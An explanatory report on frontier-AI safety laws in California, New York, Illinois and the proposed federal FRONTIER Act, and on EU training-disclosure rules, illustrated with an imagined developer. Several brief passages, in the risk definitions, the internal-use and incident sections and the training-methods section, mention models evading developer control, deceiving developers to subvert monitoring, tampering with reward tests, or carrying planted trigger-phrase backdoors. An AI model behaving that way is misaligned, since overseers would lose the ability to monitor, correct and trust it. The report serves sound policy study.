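# Mandatory safety audits and training disclosures for the largest AI developers

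## What disclosure and audit rules are, and how they came about

Disclosure and audit rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws that require the companies building the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to government. Some also require a company to let an outside auditor check its conduct. The laws address rare but very large risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and Illinois did so in July 2026. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. All four measures let the developer decide whether to release a model.

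### Training, weights and computing operations

The AI models these laws cover are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software feeds the model text, images or other data, compares its output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training on narrower material, called fine-tuning, adjust the same weights again. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Legislators therefore treat the theft of weights as a separate danger.

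Training consists of arithmetic, and one addition or multiplication counts as one operation. The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An early California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with the minimum peak speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations running at that speed. Real clusters take longer because they run below their peak.

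A general-purpose model above the threshold is a frontier model, and a company that has trained or begun training one is a frontier developer. The state laws place their heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Legislators care about dangerous capability, but nobody can measure that in a model that does not yet exist, so they use the number of operations in training as a stand-in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main advantage of this measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they need the estimate for their own budgets. Test results are available only after training, and the number of users only after release. Developers therefore know early whether the law will cover them. The measure also has some connection to capability, since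 greater scale has driven much of the recent improvement in models. The computing power used to train the leading models has been growing about fourfold a year.

But training compute is a rough measure, and Bommasani and colleagues advise against using it alone. Developers have learned to get better results by using more computing power while a model answers, which adds nothing to the training total. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, so a model below the threshold today may match an earlier one above it. Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure without a way to monitor the developer's machines. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and lets the regulator weigh other evidence too, such as benchmark results and the number of business users. California responded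 to these problems by requiring a yearly review of its definitions, starting in 2027.

### Four tools that are easy to confuse

In public debate, people often conflate four ways of dealing with a risky model. The four differ in who does the work and what happens to the release.

- Disclosure means that the developer tells the public or the government something. Under SB 53, the California law of 2025, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, which covers such things as the model's intended uses and, for a large frontier developer, a summary of its risk assessments.
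- An audit means that an outsider checks the developer against a standard. The bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) would have a "third party verifier" report every year on whether a large frontier developer had kept to its own safety framework, the published document in which it says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. That is a compliance audit. An auditor who judged whether the framework was good enough in the first place would be making an adequacy assessment, which is a harder job.
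- An evaluation tests the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. The developer can run such tests, or pay a contractor to run them, or open the model to independent researchers. An audit of a company may draw on evaluations, but a company can pass a compliance audit with a model that scores alarmingly on them, provided it did what its framework promised in that event.
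- Approval before release means that a company needs a yes from government first. American air-pollution law works this way for large emitters: a chemical plant with the potential to emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit.

The American AI laws require disclosure and, in some versions, audits. Where they mention evaluations, they mainly require developers to describe them. Supporters call these laws "light-touch" because they apply to only a handful of firms and don't require approval before a model is released. Opponents of regulation use the same term to mean much less, only voluntary commitments and the enforcement of existing laws.

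### SB 1047 and its veto

The history of these rules begins with SB 1047, a California bill that required more of developers than any of its successors. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or a model's own conduct, or harms of similar gravity. The bill forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

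That prohibition was still not an approval scheme. The developer made the judgement, and the Attorney General could sue if it judged badly.

From January 1, 2026, the bill's audit clause would have required a developer to hire a third-party auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The Attorney General could have demanded the full version. The auditor would have had to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply, list any breaches, examine the company's internal controls, and sign the report. The audit standard was "compliance with the requirements of this section", which included the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which goes well beyond checking whether the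 developer had kept its own promises. Later audit proposals narrowed this part of the auditor's role.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that overlooked them could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and accepted that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did not act. The message does not mention audits, so it is no evidence that he objected to the bill's audit clause.

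### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead the work, and their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025.

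The group took no position on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify." It reasoned that developers know their technology best, so policy should begin with what they can tell the public and then give others the means to check it. Its case for disclosure rested on how little developers were telling the public. On a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 34 percent for openness about training data, 31 percent for risk mitigation, and 15 percent for a model's effects once people were using it.

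The group then turned to history. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and energy companies had documented the risks of climate change internally while the public debated them without that evidence. The group said it did not ascribe the same motives to AI companies, but argued that the firm holding the evidence has a conflict of interest whatever its intentions. It called third-party risk assessment "essential".

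Most of the group's concrete advice concerned independent researchers who test models. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so these researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued, and the group favoured a legal safe harbour for them. The report also discusses the importance of third-party auditing and of transparency to certified auditors, but it does not set out a yearly statutory audit like the one in SB 1047. Readers had some grounds for interpreting it as a recommendation for audits, though a legislature could adopt much of the report without requiring them.

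### SB 53: disclosure without the audit

California's legislature did so with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The act's text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the expert group with "sound principles". Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone.

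The ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audit are gone. A large developer must instead describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risk, and state in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators took part. A company could lawfully use no outsiders, as long as it disclosed this.

The legislature departed from its advisers on third-party evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as "key instruments" of transparency. The findings at the start of the law repeat their sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

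The new law still selects models by computing power, the feature that Newsom had criticised most. It also adds a test of company revenue, although the expert group had cautioned against generic tests of company size. The legislature explained in its findings that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks later and may then need a separate law. Because the duties were now much lighter, a blunt test of who bears them did less harm, and Newsom signed the law.

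### New York's RAISE Act

New York was working on its own bill in the same months. Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. When he introduced it, Bores listed four demands in a memo: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, do not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The first version required large developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the Attorney General, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a history of the bill by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

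The audit clause was removed from the bill that spring. According to PolicyRisk, the legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, written the following week, described the audit requirement as already gone. The California report, which argued for independent assessment, came out five days after the vote. Bores said another of his four demands, whistleblower protection, was dropped because his office believed existing labour law already protected most whistleblowers. MultiState doesn't explain why the audits were dropped.

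The legislature dropped the audit clause six months before Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite of the bill. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that was nearly verbatim SB 53, City & State (2025) reported. AI firms and start-ups had been urging her to bring the bill closer to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The compromise removed a prohibition, similar to one in SB 1047, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In exchange, the sponsors kept some stricter terms than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and gained a dedicated oversight office. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the legislature wrote the agreed changes into law in 2026.

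As a result, the two states' rules became nearly the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that they now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Developers therefore don't have to write two sets of documents, a benefit the California expert group had urged states to seek. The alignment also meant that neither state required an audit.

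### The audit returns, and Congress enters

Gounardes tried again on May 15, 2026, with the verification bill already mentioned. The verifier would check whether the developer had complied with its own framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements matched what the verifier found. The most important way this is narrower than SB 1047's audit is that the verifier would not decide whether the safeguards were reasonable. The verifier would also point out where the framework was too vague to assess compliance, which is sensible because a company that writes its own standard has a reason to write it loosely. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the state could do the work.

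Meanwhile, Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026.

By then, it was also in question whether states or the federal government should make the rules. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). His administration's National Policy Framework for AI then called for preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the call covered state laws on "AI development", the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot replace state statutes with a national standard without an act of Congress.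 On July 23, 2026, seventeen days after the signing in Illinois, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate the largest developers nationally and uses a different size test from the states' revenue threshold.

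## What developers must publish and report

California's law was the model for the others. Illinois based its act largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act repeats many of the same clauses. All four measures require both public documents and reports that go only to government. Some seemingly small differences between them determine whether government learns of a serious event at all.

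The wording comes from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
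|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework from January 1, 2028 | Framework and registration one year after enactment |
| Size line for the heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months |
| Safety framework | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As California | Information on nine topics, plus federal minimum requirements |
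| Transparency report | By the time of release | Same | Same; risk summaries machine-readable | Same; machine-readable |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with life at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Same | Same | Always reportable |
| Internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As New York | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the government accepts |
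| Registration | None | Every two years | Yearly | Yearly |
| Redactions | Justify them; keep the original five years | Same | Same | Same, and send the original to government |
| False statements | Ban covers catastrophic risk generally | Same | Same | Ban covers knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Main government reader | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |

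An imagined company, Larkfield, can show the order in which the duties fall due. It has $2 billion in annual revenue, has spent $3 billion on AI development in the past three years, and employs engineers in California, New York and Illinois. It starts training its first frontier model in January 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would displace the state laws on these matters, and Larkfield would have to meet its requirements instead of the states'.

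### Which harms count

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. In all three states, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
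- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The states exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. The "single incident" condition also leaves out harm that accumulates through many small events, such as a million minor frauds.

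Law firms have given different casualty thresholds for New York. The amended statute sets the threshold at "more than fifty people", the same as California's. The confusion probably comes from the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes as using a different concept, "critical harm". Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier article, so summaries of the 2025 text no longer describe the law.

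The FRONTIER Act keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but widens the part on weapons. It adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". In a common scenario, a human hacker uses a model to write malicious software and then launches the attack personally. The state definitions would generally not cover this, however large the damage, because a human is directing the conduct. With cyber weapons added, the federal definition would cover it if the model's help was not publicly available.

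### The safety framework

Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer when it begins training. The state laws give it no grace period for publishing its framework, so the framework should be on its website when training starts. The FRONTIER Act would give a company 90 days to publish after it first qualifies.

The central part of the framework describes how the company uses test results to make decisions. The company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether the model reaches them. It applies safeguards in response and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. Larkfield, for example, might set one threshold at the point where the model could give a biology student practical help in growing a dangerous virus. If the model reached that threshold, Larkfield might add filters that block such answers and then judge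 whether the filters were strong enough for release. The state laws require Larkfield to describe this process, but they don't dictate where to set the threshold or how strong the filters must be.

The framework must also cover seven other topics:

- how the company uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report
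- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry all this out
- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The company must review the document at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot lower a threshold shortly before a release and leave the public with the old text.

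California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the company "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's finding that California and New York require identical frameworks is therefore right about the topics, but New York requires more on each one. To describe its approach to securing weights, Larkfield might tell California that it applies access controls in proportion to the risk. A detailed account for New York would cover which staff can reach the weights, what approval they need, how the company monitors copying, and what happens when an alarm goes off.

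New York's statute does not define "in detail", so the extra duty is hard to measure. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules that may eventually clarify it. In the meantime, a developer that wants one document for all three states has reason to write to New York's standard. But the developer must comply with its own framework, and every specific promise creates another way to break the law, so it also has reason to prefer general statements, which are hard to violate.

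The FRONTIER Act would require "information relating to how" the company carries out the bill's list of tasks, which leaves the required level of detail open. It would also require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days of enactment, and those regulations could matter more than the bill's wording. The list has no separate item on managing risks from internal use, but the bill would require the company to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally.

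Sources also differ on when Illinois's requirements start. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the framework and audit duties a year later. The statute (Illinois General Assembly, Public Act 104-0538) supports the later date for the framework, in a clause that opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". The clauses on transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries contain no such delay. The gap should make little practical difference during 2027, because California and New York will already require the same companies to publish a framework.

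### Registration and ownership

A large frontier developer such as Larkfield may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without first filing a disclosure statement in that state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. Larkfield must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The FRONTIER Act has a similar yearly filing, but California has none.

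A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the company, or who did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Each government publishes the list of companies that have filed, without their contact details. The companies pay the cost of running the system.

Registration somewhat resembles a permit in that a company cannot lawfully operate without it, but none of the texts lets the agency reject a filing because the model is dangerous. The federal bill addresses dangerous models through a separate power to suspend them in an emergency.

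### Risks from models used inside the company

By June 2028 Larkfield's engineers are using the model to write code, but no customer has access to it. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model, which the laws define as making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. But the model could already be causing problems, for example by getting around the company's monitoring.

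For this period, the laws rely on confidential summaries. Every three months, Larkfield must send the three state agencies a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It can propose another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois must agree to the change, while California requires only written notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must agree.

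SB 53 originally required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but an amendment replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature. Outsiders can therefore read in the published framework how Larkfield intends to manage these risks, but they can't see the results of its assessments.

The state laws refer to "any assessment". Read literally, this requires Larkfield to summarise the assessments it has made, but not to make one every quarter. Under these laws, Larkfield must test on a schedule only if it has committed to one in its framework. The FRONTIER Act calls for "a summary of an assessment", which suggests more strongly that an assessment has to exist.

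### The transparency report

Larkfield releases the model in September 2028 and must publish a transparency report by the time of release. Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue line, must publish such a report. Most of the required information would appear on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

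The safety information is in the additional items for large developers. Larkfield must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework for this model. It may put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can more easily check claims about the model. The lists don't include the data or the amount of computing power used in training.

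The FRONTIER Act requires frontier developers of every size to report the same items, including risk assessments and their results. However, this covers only assessments conducted under a safety framework, which only large developers must have, so a smaller developer without one might have little to report about risk assessments. The bill lets a developer postpone publication if it releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer must then send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that release, and publish it when it first releases the model without such obligations.

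When Larkfield later updates the model, it must report again only if the change is substantial. Under the state laws, it explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The federal bill gives examples of changes that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria.

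### Redactions and false statements

The state laws let Larkfield redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Larkfield must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted material for five years. The states don't require it to send that material to an agency when it publishes the redacted version, so an official who doubts a redaction first has to obtain the original.

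The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give the government more information but may let them give the public less. A developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of its safety framework, but the bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to what the developer may redact from the public version. Because a safety framework largely consists of descriptions of such mechanisms, a developer that interpreted the phrase broadly could withhold much of the framework's substance from the public while complying fully with its duty to the government.

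The states' rules on false statements are broader. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. These bans also cover statements outside the required documents, so a misleading blog post or interview could violate them. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

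The FRONTIER Act's general ban covers only statements in transparency reports that the company knows are inaccurate or misleading. If Larkfield's chief executive exaggerated the company's security in a speech, the state laws might apply, but this federal clause would not.

### When the weights are stolen

In November 2028 an intruder copies Larkfield's weights. Because nobody has yet been hurt, Larkfield owes no incident report in California, New York or Illinois, even though legislators treat weight theft as a danger in its own right.

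Under the state laws, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already occurred. These are unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, that results in death or bodily injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

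The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. Larkfield would have to report the November theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Officials could then help find the stolen copy or warn likely targets before the thief used it, whereas the state laws may not require a report until after the damage is done.

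Suppose that in December somebody uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Larkfield must now report the incident in all three states. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred. New York also allows the period to run from when the company determines that one occurred. California gives it 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The California period may also start later, because a company could argue that it didn't discover the incident until it finished investigating.

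If the attack is still under way and threatens other patients, Larkfield must alert the police or another suitable public authority within 24 hours. This rule covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, it would not have applied in November even if Larkfield had expected the thief to kill someone, because under state law a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after someone is hurt.

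The report can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. In Illinois, it goes to both the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. Officials must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials may choose whether to review those reports.

The public can't get the incident reports through state public-records laws. It will mostly see yearly summaries that group incidents together and don't identify the companies. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's from January 2029. The federal bill would require a similar report to Congress and the President from January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may sometimes be able to guess which company an anonymous entry describes.

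All three states let a developer satisfy their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois will designate a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits similar to the state's own.

### Employees who report problems

Larkfield's staff could still bring the November theft to officials' attention. A security engineer might discover, for example, that the company never installed the access controls it promised in its framework. Not following the framework breaks the law even if the company didn't have to report the theft.

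California and Illinois protect an employee who discloses such a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The engineer can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with power over the matter or, in Illinois, the emergency management agency. Larkfield may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. It must tell covered employees about their rights and run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. It must send the person who used the channel monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

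These clauses protect employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer very likely qualifies, but a salesperson who heard about the missing controls would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Illinois amended its general law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. According to the committee analysis, California's legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections. This could leave outside specialists unprotected by SB 53 when a company hires them to test its models.

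California also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can issue temporary orders while the case continues and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

New York's amended act contains no whistleblower section. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, which covers the whole bill, doesn't list one either. An engineer in New York would therefore depend on existing labour law, which Bores's office considered sufficient for most whistleblowers.

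## What must be disclosed about training

Larkfield could meet all the American duties described so far without revealing how it made its model. Training disclosure, which would fill that gap, covers four subjects: computing power and the start of a training run; training data; training methods and the safety tests done during training; and the extent to which AI systems build the next model. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report to cover a model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but not its training data or computing power. The rules on training come mostly from the European Union and a separate California law on data.

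| Subject | Who must disclose it now | Who receives it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and start of training | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, under EU law | European Commission | Safety |
| Training data | Developers of general-purpose models, under EU law; developers of generative AI offered to Californians, under AB 2013 | The public | Copyright and privacy |
| Methods and tests during training | Developers of general-purpose models, under EU law, with exceptions for open-source models | EU and national regulators, on request | Safety |
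| How far AI systems build the next model | Nobody, under a specific rule | Federal officials, under several bills | Safety |

### Computing power and the start of training

A developer can estimate its computing power from its machines, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed they actually achieve and the time they run. It can also work from the design of the model. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of the six produce the model's output, and four work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights and 35 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about

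6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for answers that score well. A model could therefore cross the line some time after its first training run ended.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, because the law presumes that a model of that size poses "systemic risk". The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, so they can give notice before the model exists. Early notice matters because a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would pass the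 threshold in about 28 hours. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, so the public should learn which models these are, though not necessarily how much computing power each one took.

No American law requires a similar notice. Registration in New York and Illinois will show that a company has at least begun to train a frontier model, since only such companies have to file. But the filing identifies the company and its owners, not its models, and Larkfield would file nothing new when it started training a second model. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, even though the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. To stop a training run, the Secretary would have to learn about it from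 another source, such as an incident report or an auditor.

The federal government once tried to obtain this information. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies were to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters were to report the clusters' location and computing power.

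In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting quarterly, but never issued a final version. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. That ended the reporting duty because Congress had not written it into a statute.

### Training data

The EU's rule on data reaches much further down the market than its notification rule. Any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if the model falls far below 10^25 operations or is open-source. The Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. A developer that fills it in must:

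- give the amount of text, images and other material in broad ranges
- name the large public datasets it used, and indicate whether it licensed private ones
- identify its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, and when they ran
- list the web domains from which it took the most content, covering the top 10 percent (smaller companies may list fewer)
- disclose whether it used customers' data or synthetic data, which is material that an AI model generated
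- describe how it respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

The template doesn't require a list of individual works. A photographer could learn that a developer had scraped the website that hosts her pictures, but she couldn't tell from the summary whether a particular picture was in the training data. Knowing about the scraping may still be enough to justify a letter to the developer or a request for documents in a lawsuit. Under the AI Act, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights.

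California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, has similar aims. It covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if Californians can use them and the developer released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small company that fine-tunes another firm's model and offers the result to the public can count as a developer. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

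The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. Among other things, it must list the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (in general ranges), and the period in which it collected the data. It must also disclose whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether it used synthetic data.

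Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law's terms were too vague to follow. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeded. He accepted that dataset details could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, were distinctive enough to qualify. He also rejected the argument that the information would be useless to consumers. The ruling was preliminary and did not finally decide xAI's claims. A company that gave the court more specific evidence about its data might do better.

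Congress could also displace the law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), citing a document from Trahan's office, reported that the draft would have displaced AB 2013. The FRONTIER Act's effect is less clear. Its preemption clause covers state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A law about summaries of training data may fall outside all three.

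These data rules do more for copyright and privacy than for safety. A list of websites reveals little about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Training data can affect safety, for example if a developer trains a model on detailed virology experiments, or if an attacker plants text in the data that makes the model misbehave in response to a certain phrase. But to find such problems, an investigator would need to know what was in particular datasets, how the developer filtered them and who had access to them, and neither summary is that detailed.

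A proposal by Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, comes closer. His draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require a large developer to describe, in its safety framework, its controls over the provenance of datasets and code, and the chain of custody for what it produces in training. Those records could help an investigator trace planted data to its source.

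### Training methods and tests along the way

Training methods affect safety more directly. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. The developer's choice of rewards and its response when it catches such behaviour therefore affect how far anyone can trust the finished model. Testing the model during training can also reveal a dangerous capability months before release, while the developer can still stop or change the training.

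Under the AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It covers the model's design and training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, and the data, computing power and energy used. For models with systemic risk, it also covers safety testing and the fine-tuning done to make the model behave as intended. The public has no right to see this documentation. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

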